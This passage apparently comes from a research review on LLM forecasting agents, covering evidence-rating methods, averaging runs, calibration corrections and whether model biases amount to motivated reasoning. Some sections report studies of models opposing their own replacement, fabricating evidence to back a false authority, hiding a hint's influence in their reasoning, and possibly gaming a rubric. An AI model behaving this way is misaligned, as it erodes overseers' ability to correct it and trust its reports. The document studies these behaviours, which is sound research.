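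Suppose the results get an 8 for Yes and a 5 for No. Murphy adds 0.5 to each rating so that a zero can't produce an infinite ratio, which gives 8.5 / 5.5, or about 1.55. It then shrinks this ratio to allow for overlap between searches. At the setting that worked best for the top version, the ratio falls to about 1.16, which raises a forecast of 50% to 54%.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index. Using the market price where there was one and 50% otherwise scored 63.1, so the ratings added a little. The ordinary agent, which read the same evidence and wrote down a revised probability, scored 70.4. This method did worse than the agent even though Murphy chose its adjustment using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured it.

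The result shows that making a model judge the evidence from both sides doesn't automatically improve its revisions. It doesn't show that considering both answers is a bad idea, because the ratings have limits. They came from Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller of the two Gemini models, and a scale from 0 to 10 is crude. A set of search results can also contain one decisive fact among many irrelevant ones, and a rating of how typical the whole set looks may not reflect it.

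### Rewarding an agent for keeping counterevidence

An agent may stop following an instruction as its context fills up, and its summary may leave out objections it found. Training is another way to make agents keep those objections. Chai and colleagues train an agent that replaces its raw search results with a summary, using rubric rewards, which grade the agent's work against written criteria. A rubric can give credit for including counterevidence in the summary, so that the agent can use it in later revisions.

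A reward based only on the final Brier score gives an agent much weaker guidance than a rubric, which can directly penalise leaving out an important objection. The agent might leave one out and still score well because the event happened anyway. Over many questions such omissions should worsen its scores, but it is hard to trace a bad score back to one missing sentence.

The agent could learn to satisfy the rubric by filling its summary with weak objections, or by recording a strong one and then ignoring it. The agent that forecast new EU sanctions amendments on Iran wrote down the best argument against its forecast but still gave a probability of 95%, and it might have earned full marks for keeping counterevidence.

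Rewards can also depend on how the agent's belief changes, not just on the final outcome, as in training work by Auzina and colleagues (2026) that Murphy cites. If such a reward favours movement towards the outcome that later occurs, the model is rewarded for an objection only when it moves the forecast that way. But a single outcome is a noisy measure of an objection's quality, because events sometimes happen despite good objections.

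The best way to test a rubric would be to train two agents that differ only in whether they get credit for keeping counterevidence, then compare their forecasts on new questions. Comparing a trained agent with an untrained one wouldn't be enough, because training also gives an agent practice at forecasting.

### Pre-mortems in the best forecasts

Some indirect evidence comes from what accurate forecasters write. Liptay and colleagues built a forecasting system with a Brier score of 0.119 on BTF-2, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked how its written explanations differed from those of ordinary agents.

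The psychologist Philip Tetlock listed ten habits associated with good human forecasting, drawing on a research programme called the Good Judgment Project. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked these habits by how prominent they were in each explanation. The table shows how often four of them ranked in the top three.

| Habit | Best system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong (pre- or post-mortem) | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
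| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Allowing for rare surprises | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |

The pre-mortem here comes closer than the one Schoenegger and colleagues tested to telling a model to look for the opposite case, because it involves starting from the forecast and looking for ways it could fail. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the best system differs from the others mainly in its awareness of uncertainty and of the limits of its knowledge.

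These are rankings, so a habit can drop out of the top three because others are more prominent. Hunting for information took up one of the three places in nearly all the single agents' explanations. Liptay and colleagues' human experts thought this comparison was unrealistic, because the best system structured its explanations differently. But the gap in pre-mortems remains if we leave out hunting for information. Pre-mortems then make up about 14% of the best system's remaining top-three places, compared with 2% to 5% for the single agents.

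The larger problem is that the best system differed from the others in more than its explanations. Liptay and colleagues list several methods that improve accuracy, including averaging runs, forecasting related questions and correcting biases in the explanations. Methods like these could account for the system's higher accuracy, even if writing more pre-mortems didn't help. The single agents' results do little to settle this, because Opus was the most accurate of the three and wrote the most pre-mortems, but Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and wrote fewer.

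The evidence from people is stronger in one respect, because it includes a randomised trial. Liptay and colleagues cite the trial, in which training on these principles improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 12%. But the training covered all the principles together, so we can't tell from the trial how much the pre-mortem contributed.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments randomly assigns forecasting agents to search for the opposite case and then scores their probabilities. Xiao and Yu tested this kind of instruction but scored answers to factual questions. Schoenegger and colleagues scored probabilities but used models that couldn't search. Murphy's agent could search and gave probabilities, but the comparison changed several things at once.

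A trial should compare an agent told to look for opposing evidence with one given a neutral instruction, such as to look for the most informative evidence it hasn't yet seen. Both should get the same number of extra searches. Otherwise the agent told to look for opposing evidence will probably run more searches, and the extra material could improve its forecast whichever side that material supports. The comparison would also test whether looking for opposing evidence is the best use of the extra searches.

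The trial would also need to compare the instruction with a statistical correction, fitted on earlier questions, that moves forecasts towards or away from 50%. If the instruction did no better, searching for the opposite case would add nothing beyond what the correction could provide.

Measuring the effect of telling a model to look for the opposite case would take many questions. With 100 questions and four models, Schoenegger and colleagues couldn't distinguish a gain of 0.009 in the Brier score from chance. BTF-2 has 1,417 questions, which Liptay and colleagues say is enough to detect differences as small as 0.004.

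## What averaging several runs can and cannot correct

A developer can also run an agent several times and average the forecasts, hoping some runs will find what others missed. This helps more when the runs make different mistakes.

### What an average removes

Take one question with outcome y (1 or 0), several forecasts pᵢ and their average p̄. Each run's error has two parts:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

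Square both sides and average over the runs. The cross term disappears, because the runs' distances from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the runs − variance among the runs

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, trace this identity to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. It holds exactly for the Brier score, whether or not the runs are independent. Because variance can't be negative, the average forecast never scores worse than the runs do on average, though it can score worse than the best run.

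The table applies the identity to three sets of runs on a question where the answer turns out to be No.

| Forecasts | Average score of the runs | Variance | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 70% | 0.277 | 0.027 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

Averaging three runs that all forecast 70% gives 70%. If they all started from the same mistaken first guess and none corrected it, the average has the same error as each run.

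Disagreement between runs doesn't by itself improve the average, either. Averaging the runs at 30%, 50% and 70% gives the same score as averaging three runs at 50%, because their extra variance only cancels their extra error. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) warns against using this kind of identity to argue that a more varied crowd will be more accurate. Adding random noise to every run would increase the variance but also make the runs less accurate.

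Murphy's five WorldAtlas runs diverged because different searches led to different conclusions. The final forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20, so their variance was about 0.04. The average forecast of 57% scored about 0.32, so a typical run, whose score includes that variance, scored about 0.36.

Averaging cut a typical run's error by about 0.04, or roughly a ninth. The sceptical run, which ended at 28%, scored 0.08, far better than the average, but nobody could have known in advance which run to trust. If WorldAtlas had changed its maps, the sceptical run would have scored 0.52, worse than the average's 0.18.

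### How much repeated runs share

Alur and colleagues compared single forecasts with averages of ten on a set of ForecastBench questions. Averaging improved the score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 (lower is better), and taking the median did about as well, at 0.1138. On a larger set of market questions, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

These scores also give a rough limit on what additional runs could do. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the error that comes from variation between runs. Here that reduction was 0.0042, so averaging unlimited runs would remove about 0.0047 in total and bring the score down to about 0.1135. The rest comes from mistakes that the runs share and from chance in the events themselves, which is why even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on coin flips.

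Liptay and colleagues found a larger gain on 1,367 of the BTF-2 questions by averaging four runs, two by Claude Opus 4.6 and one each by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, either run | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.074–0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Average of the four runs | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
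| More elaborate forecaster | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |

The four runs scored 0.138 on average, and combining them gave a score 0.013 lower. The combined forecast beat the best single agent by only 0.005 because the average included two weaker models.

The average had better discrimination (last column, higher is better) than any single agent. It matched the more elaborate forecaster on this measure, and nearly all of the gap in their scores came from calibration. Averaging may therefore capture much of the information in the runs but leave the probabilities too high or too low.

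Liptay and colleagues also ran Opus eight times on each of 200 questions that Gemini 3 Pro had found difficult. On 89 questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%, so neither an average nor a majority vote could have reached the right side. All eight were on the right side on 36 questions, and the runs split on the other 75. The typical spread among forecasts for the same question was only about 8 points.

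Those 89 unanimous failures don't all show bad reasoning. Events with a 20% chance still happen one time in five, and questions chosen because another model scored badly on them will include many such surprises.

Estimation questions with known answers avoid this problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 small and medium-sized open models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The models didn't search, and they worked in teams of up to thirty copies. About 91% of the variation in a model's errors came from error shared by all its answers to the same question. Averaging the answers of a thirty-copy team reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single copy. If the copies' errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, averaging would have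 reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

The standard formula for the effective number of independent answers shows why:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of answers and r is the correlation between their errors across questions. With 30 answers and a correlation of 0.906, the effective number of answers is 1.1.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then had team members read one another's answers and revise their own. This removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left the shared error unchanged. So copies of a model that agree after a discussion aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Raising the models' randomness setting changed team error by about 1% at most.

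A model given identical inputs may barely vary between runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variation in the forecasts was between responses rather than between repeated calls on the same response. Runs of a search agent can differ more, because each run can find different pages.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

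Averaging forecasts from several models should help more than averaging repeated runs of one, provided the models' errors differ. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro takes from earlier research on human forecasters. Spiro concludes that the three models work like one noisy forecaster.

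That conclusion is too strong, because forecasting errors are correlated even when forecasters have nothing in common. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each predict 50% plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The outcome adds a shared variance of 0.25 to their errors, and each forecaster's random error adds 0.04, so the correlation is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. A fair comparison with people would need human forecasts on the same questions.

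Spiro's better evidence for a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the probability of Yes, by an average of 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points.

Aitchison and colleagues tested newer models on 113 questions from the tournament that included the WorldAtlas question. They looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models, one of which they had trained for forecasting. The best combination used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

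Grok 4 was third best on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best combination of models without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 possible teams using the same 113 questions they scored it on, which inflates the winning team's score, and they give no margins of error. All the models also received the same research, gathered in advance, so the test measures the benefit of combining different judgments about shared evidence. A fact missing from that research would have been missing for every model.

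Other evidence suggests that averaging may help less when it includes only the strongest models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, cites research on more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors.

Douven tried to learn which models to combine. Fifteen models answered questions from the prediction site Manifold without searching, and Douven scored the combinations on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The simple average scored 0.313, worse than always saying 50%. A statistical model trained on earlier questions to combine the forecasts scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' rather than to more accurate models. With only fifteen models, that pattern could be due to chance.

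Much of the improvement may also come from less extreme forecasts. One formula that Douven recovered used just two models and scored 0.243, but its forecasts can only range from 27% to 73%. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the formula may have gained most of its advantage over the average by avoiding confident mistakes.

### A supervisor that settles disagreements

A simple average gives every run the same weight, even if one of them has found a decisive fact. Alur and colleagues tried to improve on it with a supervisor agent, which searches for information to settle disagreements among ten forecasts. The supervisor then writes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the new forecast is better. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

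They compared it with a supervisor that couldn't search and one that could only pick one of the ten forecasts.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor picks one forecast | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor without search | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor with search | 0.1125 |

Only the supervisor with search beat the simple average. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to combine the forecasts directly tends to give outliers too much weight. The extra weight would have helped in the WorldAtlas case, where the outlier was right, but an outlier can also come from a run that misread a page.

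The supervisor with search beat the average by 0.0015, but this gain is uncertain because two estimates of the score for a single forecast, 0.1182 and 0.1199, differ by slightly more (0.0017). Alur and colleagues mention falling back on the average only when describing the supervisor with search, so some of its lead over the supervisor without search may come from leaving most forecasts at the average.

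Murphy tried a similar method and found that it did worse than the simple average. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Murphy's final model received the reasoning from each run but not the probabilities, so it had no direct measure of how far apart the forecasts were. Murphy also doesn't mention a rule for keeping the average when the model had low confidence. The result is preliminary and reported without scores, so it's hard to say how much it should count against the supervisor.

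### Disagreement as a reason to search

With a supervisor of this kind, a developer wouldn't have to tell every agent to look for evidence against its first guess. The developer could run the agent a few times as usual and order extra searches only when the runs disagree about something that matters.

Disagreement between runs gives a supervisor a specific question to research, which a standing instruction to find objections does not. In the WorldAtlas case, a supervisor could have followed up the sceptical run's point about static maps by checking how quickly the site updated them after earlier renamings, such as Swaziland becoming Eswatini in 2018. A quick update would have favoured Yes and a slow one No.

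Searching only after the runs disagree also directs searches to the questions where they can change the forecast more. If a developer can run 100 extra searches across 100 questions, a standing instruction uses one search on each question. If the runs seriously disagree on 20 questions, the developer could instead run five searches on each of those.

Runs can disagree because an event is hard to predict, even when none of them has missed a fact. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a study of financial forecasts, found a much weaker link between disagreement and error after adjusting for how volatile each asset had been. So it makes sense for a supervisor to read the runs' reasons as well as measure their spread.

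The amount of disagreement between runs also seems to be a poor guide to how cautious the final forecast should be. Murphy used runs that hadn't seen a market price to test a rule that could pull the average towards 50% when the runs disagreed. The best setting didn't pull the average at all.

A more serious weakness is that runs do not disagree when they make the same mistake. Both runs on EU sanctions against Iran gave 95%, and the two runs on the Nigerian strike gave 72% and 75%. A supervisor that searched only after a disagreement would not have searched in either case. A standing instruction has an advantage here because it applies even when every run agrees.

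A developer could reserve some searches for questions where all the runs confidently agree, or add a run by a model that tends to reason differently. Nobody has yet compared searching when runs disagree with always telling the model to look for evidence against its forecast, using the same number of searches for each.

### Correcting forecasts that are too cautious

The statistical correction that Alur and colleagues apply at the end is called Platt scaling. It works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

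new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50%, while b moves all of them towards Yes or towards No. Alur and colleagues set a to √3 (about 1.73), a value proposed in earlier research, and b to zero. A forecast of 50% then stays the same, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%.

The correction improved the simple average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about four times the supervisor's gain over the same average. The complete system, which includes the supervisor, also scored 0.1076, so it's unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once the forecasts are corrected.

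The hedging that Alur and colleagues want to correct can be large, with a model giving perhaps 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They suspect that training on human feedback causes it, but they don't test this. Their examples also show the hedging less clearly than the overall improvement does. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming world record would survive another month, although the record's history suggested more than 99% for any given week. But the month included the Paris Olympics, when a new record was more likely than usual, so some extra doubt was reasonable.

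An average of several runs can be too cautious even if no single run is. Suppose five runs start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds of Yes. Each run correctly forecasts 67%, so the average is also 67%. But a forecaster with all five pieces would multiply the odds by 32 and forecast 97%. If the five runs had all found the same article, 67% would be right, and moving the average further from 50% would count that article more than once.

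This may be why the correction helps people too. Alur and colleagues applied it to the median forecasts of superforecasters. The best value of a was 1.72, almost the same as the value they used for their own system. The need for a correction therefore isn't good evidence that language models are unusually underconfident.

Not every system needs such a correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it raised Kimi K2.5's Brier Index by 0.7 points with market prices and 1.5 without. With b set to zero, the correction also can't remove a general lean towards Yes like the one Spiro found. It would raise a 60% forecast even if such events happened less than half the time.

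The same goes for a first guess that all the runs share. The correction would have moved the average WorldAtlas forecast from 57% to 62%, worsening its score from 0.32 to 0.38. Such losses are acceptable if forecasts of 57% come true more than 57% of the time, which a developer can check on past questions. The answer may differ by type of question. Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics, so a value of a that improved forecasts for one group would worsen them for the other.

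## Is this motivated reasoning?

To call an error motivated reasoning is to claim that the forecaster made it because it wanted a particular answer. Most experiments on language models show how far an answer moved, but not why. A statistical correction can improve forecasts whatever caused the errors.

### Wanting an answer and wanting the right answer

The standard account of motivated reasoning is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes between two goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the methods that seem most likely to lead to it. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and uses the memories, rules and standards of proof most likely to support it.

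People with a directional goal still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they usually give up the conclusion they wanted if they can't. They don't notice that a different goal would have led them to a different case, so a sensible list of reasons doesn't show that someone reasoned impartially.

In the 1970s, critics argued that psychologists could explain all the supposed evidence for motivated reasoning without mentioning wishes. The uneven ratings of research on the death penalty are one example, because anyone who already has good reason to think executions deter murder should be suspicious of a study that finds otherwise, whatever they would like to be true.

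An experiment by Klein and Kunda avoids this problem. People watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a quiz, and others expected him to be their opponent. Those who expected a partner rated him as better at history. Those who expected an opponent thought luck mattered more and that the average student would do better. The experimenters assigned the roles at random, and a role carried no information about the man's ability, so prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

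Kunda also describes a 1951 study that is closer to forecasting. Children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack, knowing what share of the cards had pictures. More of them guessed they would draw a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. They gave guesses rather than probabilities, though, so the points may have changed their guesses without changing how likely they thought a picture was.

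Equivalent evidence for a language model would come from an experiment that randomly assigns the model a stake in the answer and finds that the stake changes which evidence it looks for or how it weighs the same evidence. None of the forecasting experiments described so far randomly assigned a stake. For example, the agent that forecast whether the EU would adopt new amendments to its Iran sanctions had nothing to gain from a Yes answer.

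### Giving a model something to lose

The closest existing test concerns software upgrades. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios comparing a deployed AI model with a possible replacement that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed model and once as the replacement, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the upgrade as the deployed model but supported it as the replacement.

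This reversal rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. A model that flipped a coin each time would reverse this way in 25% of scenarios, but it would vote against itself in both roles in another 25%, which the tested models very rarely did. When a model judged the same scenario as an outsider, its verdict usually matched its verdict as the replacement. For the models with the highest rates, the outsider verdict often differed from their verdict as the deployed model. So most of the distortion occurred when the model was the one facing replacement.

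This looks a lot like the quiz experiment. But the prompt gave the model a role, and a model trained on human writing may produce what a worker facing replacement would typically say. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures preferences revealed in choices, not the motives behind them. The models also recommended a decision rather than estimating a probability, and a model can recommend against its own replacement without misjudging the evidence.

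A low reversal rate doesn't prove good judgment either. In a separate test using real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with worse scores.

A consistent lean in one direction is weaker evidence that a model has a stake in the outcome. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of them, the two probabilities added up to more than 100% on average, which the benchmark counts as optimism. But a model that overestimates whatever event the question mentions would get the same result without favouring success. In two models, changing the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or "your friend" moved the score by less than 2 points, so the lean doesn't seem to depend on whose success it is.

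### Explanations that don't need a stake

A model might move towards a user's guess because it trusts the user. If so, a guess from a more reliable source should have more influence, and correct guesses should help. Correct guesses did help in Xiao and Yu's experiment, but they say their results are compatible with trust, sycophancy or confirmation bias. Pagadala and colleagues, however, found that when the wording was the same, users' guesses had no more influence on average than the model's own.

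Trust can also make a model abandon a good first judgment. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use tools to check other agents' work. A single false note attributed to an authority overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In some cases the model checked the work, reached the right verdict and then deferred to the note instead of defending its verdict. In others it made up evidence to support the note. Trust alone doesn't explain the made-up evidence, since a model could simply say that it was relying on the authority.

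The model may instead just be repeating words from the guess in its queries. If so, it should search for Maren Corvane even when the user says, "I doubt it was Maren Corvane." A model looking for support for the user's belief would search for other candidates. Xiao and Yu didn't test this, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Researchers could also remove the name from each query before running it and see whether accuracy recovers.

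A language model may also defend its first guess because it writes by continuing the text in front of it, and in most writing a speaker who has just given an answer goes on to defend it. If so, an earlier answer should influence the model only while it is visible, and an answer inserted by someone else should have as much influence as one the model gave. Gemma did change its answers far more often when Kumaran and colleagues hid them. But it didn't stick to a visible answer described as another model's, so the text seems to matter most when it appears to be the model's own. Similarly, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own.

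Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a drive to stay consistent, but on Kunda's account consistency is not enough for motivated reasoning. She reviews experiments in which people said something they didn't believe and then changed their attitudes to match. Their attitudes changed only when they had freely chosen to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, so she concludes that they wanted to avoid looking foolish, not just to be consistent. Nobody has shown that a similar condition applies to language models.

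A limited search budget can also make an agent look biased, because it may have to stop before it reaches the opposing evidence. If that is the cause, the bias should shrink as the budget grows, and agents should stop just as early when the first evidence goes against their guess. A motivated agent would stop early when the evidence supported its guess and keep looking when it didn't. Opus 5's mistakes in the experiment on result order fit the budget explanation, since it never chose the wrong candidate after opening the right candidate's document. But a limited budget can't explain why GLM-5 opened the evidence against a planted belief and still gave the wrong answer in a quarter of those trials.

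Finally, the agent may be using positive tests sensibly. If so, it should drop its guess when a test fails, and switch to other tests when positive ones reveal little. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* seemed to drop even correct guesses after fruitless searches, and GPT-5.2-Chat mostly tested against its guesses in a game where that worked better. Neither result suggests that the models were attached to their guesses. But sensible testing can't explain the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues found when models reasoned without new evidence. The influence of earlier text could explain it, even if the models had no stake in their beliefs.

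### Repeating studies of political reasoning

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the questions from four studies of political opinion published between 2013 and 2016. In one of the original studies, people gave their views on a 2007 US energy law. Some were told they would have to justify their loyalty to a party, which was meant to give them a directional goal. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy. People in the first group moved towards their party's position, while those in the second answered much like people given neither instruction.

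Pate and colleagues gave the models the same information and instructions, then checked whether the conditions ranked in the same order of support as they had for people. They measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Several models often declined to answer, so only 22 of the 40 possible comparisons between a model and a study had enough data.

The correlations for policy support ranged from −0.26 to 0.53. Three were significantly positive, the highest being GPT-4o mini's on the energy law, but no model matched people consistently. The researchers conclude that "base" models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. They use "base" to mean models without an assigned personality or identity, not models that have had only their initial training.

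This result counts against the idea that models automatically copy this human habit from their training text. It doesn't show that they have no directional goals, because a model without an assigned identity may not have a party loyalty to defend, unlike a person asked to justify theirs. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with assigned political identities showed human-like motivated reasoning, but when they added demographic details in a check on one study, the models didn't reproduce the human results.

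The correlations also combine the effects of motives and arguments. Some conditions changed the strength of the arguments or the scientific information, which should affect an impartial reader too. A model could therefore match people partly because it responded to the same arguments, or fail to match them because it judged the arguments differently. A more direct test would compare conditions that differ only in the goal.

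### When the reasoning leaves out the real cause

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found behavior that looks more like motivated reasoning. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label in the prompt's formatting that marked an option as correct, or an answer inserted as if the model had already given it. The inserted answer swayed the models most, which fits the explanation based on earlier text.

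Suppose a model answers A without a hint but B when a hint points to B, and its written reasoning argues for B without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning. They call a response "aligned" if the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, and "resistant" if it keeps its original answer despite the hint.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict which responses would be motivated. They left out cases where the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Using only the activations from just before the model began its reasoning, the probes ranked a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen other case between 65% and 82% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

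So there is some sign of the switch before the model starts writing its argument, but that doesn't prove it has already chosen its answer. A model is probably more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain of the answer, and the probes may be partly detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features the probes use.

Another test used probes to try to identify the hinted option from the model's activations at different points in its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, a probe was right 99% of the time at the start and 95% near the end, but did little better than chance in the middle. This suggests that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model didn't choose it, so finding the hint in the activations doesn't show that it caused the answer.

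Following an expert's suggestion on a hard question can also be sensible. The problem is that the written reasoning hides the suggestion's influence. A forecasting agent that did the same with a market price might give five reasons for a 70% forecast it had mostly copied from the market. Someone who then averaged that forecast with the price would count the price twice.

### Does motivated reasoning require a wish?

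Mirtaheri and Belkin define motivated reasoning as reasoning that justifies an answer already determined by something other than the stated reasons. This definition doesn't require the model to want anything.

A functional definition of motivated reasoning is reasonable because researchers have to infer people's wishes from behaviour too. Kunda counts any "wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome as a motive and deliberately leaves open how the mind represents it. A functional definition also covers what matters most to someone reading a forecast, which is whether the stated reasons produced the number.

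The objection is that this definition covers too much. If the hint moves from B to C, the model may argue for C just as readily, so it doesn't seem to prefer either answer. The people in the quiz experiment had a reason to prefer one conclusion, and that preference explained which arguments they accepted. Without a preference, motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from anchoring or deference followed by a poor explanation. The distinction matters because hiding an earlier answer might fix an error caused by visible text, but wouldn't remove a preference created by training.

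Training may be able to create something closer to a preference. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, define motivated reasoning as working towards "a desired outcome". They found that models rewarded in training for opposite choices later argued for opposite conclusions, even when instructed otherwise.

Replying to critics from the 1970s, Kunda argued that wishes had become the simpler explanation for people's biased reasoning because independent evidence showed that motives were at work. For instance, people usually changed their attitudes after arguing against their own beliefs, but not when a tranquilliser had blocked their emotional arousal. There is no comparable evidence yet for forecasting agents, and trust and the influence of earlier text already explain much of what researchers have found. Naming the specific error, such as deference to the user or failure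 to revise, is therefore more informative than calling it motivated reasoning.

### A test for forecasting agents

Researchers could adapt the quiz experiment to forecasting. They would give a model a question and a fixed set of articles, and tell it that its forecast will be scored for accuracy. They would then flip a coin to decide whether the model gets ten bonus points if the event happens or if it doesn't, and tell the model the result.

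The bonus has to depend on whether the event happens, not on the forecast. If the model were rewarded for a high forecast, a high forecast would be a sensible response to the reward rather than a misjudgment of the evidence. When the bonus depends on the event, an impartial forecaster should give the same probability whether the coin assigns the bonus to Yes or to No. If the forecasts average 56% when the model benefits from a Yes and 44% when it benefits from a No, the bonus has shifted the average by 12 percentage points.

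Two control conditions would help explain such a gap. In one, the bonus goes to another forecaster. If the forecasts move just as much, the model is responding to a story about winning and losing rather than to its own stake. In the other, the prompt names one outcome as the result of the coin flip but offers no bonus. This tests whether mentioning an outcome is enough to raise the model's forecast for it.

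Researchers can run this experiment without waiting for the events, because it compares forecasts with each other instead of with outcomes. They can therefore use questions about the future, whose answers can't leak into the articles. If repeated forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of about 9 points, as in some of Murphy's runs, the difference between two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 13. With 200 questions, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a real effect of 3 points would probably show up.

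The main weakness of offering points in a prompt is that they may not motivate the model. If the experiment finds no bias, the model may have reasoned impartially, or it may never have had a stake in the outcome. To create a stronger stake, researchers could first train the model on games that reward it for bringing about an assigned outcome. They would assign the outcome by coin flip in each game, so that the model learns to pursue whichever outcome it is given without learning that one is more likely. They would then ask it to forecast events it can't influence.

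A second part of the experiment would vary who the model is told made the first guess. The model would see the same guess, say 70%, in the same words, described either as its own earlier forecast or as another model's. In another condition, the model would not see the guess. When the guess is described as the model's own, a coin flip would decide whether it counts towards the model's final score. If it counts, the model would benefit from the guess being right, but the evidence would be the same.

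| Explanation | Effect of a bonus for one outcome | Effect of who made the first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in the outcome | Forecasts move towards the rewarded outcome | The model's own guess has more influence when it counts towards the score |
| Trust in the source | None | A guess from a more accurate source has more influence |
| Text already written | None | The model's own guess has more influence while visible, whether or not it counts |
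| Repeated words | Forecasts move just as much when the prompt names the outcome without a bonus | None |

The search budget and positive testing don't affect the forecasts here because the articles are fixed. Researchers could include both by repeating the experiment with agents that search a saved archive, each with the same number of calls. If a stake changed the forecasts only when agents chose their own searches, it would be affecting which evidence they looked for rather than how they weighed it.
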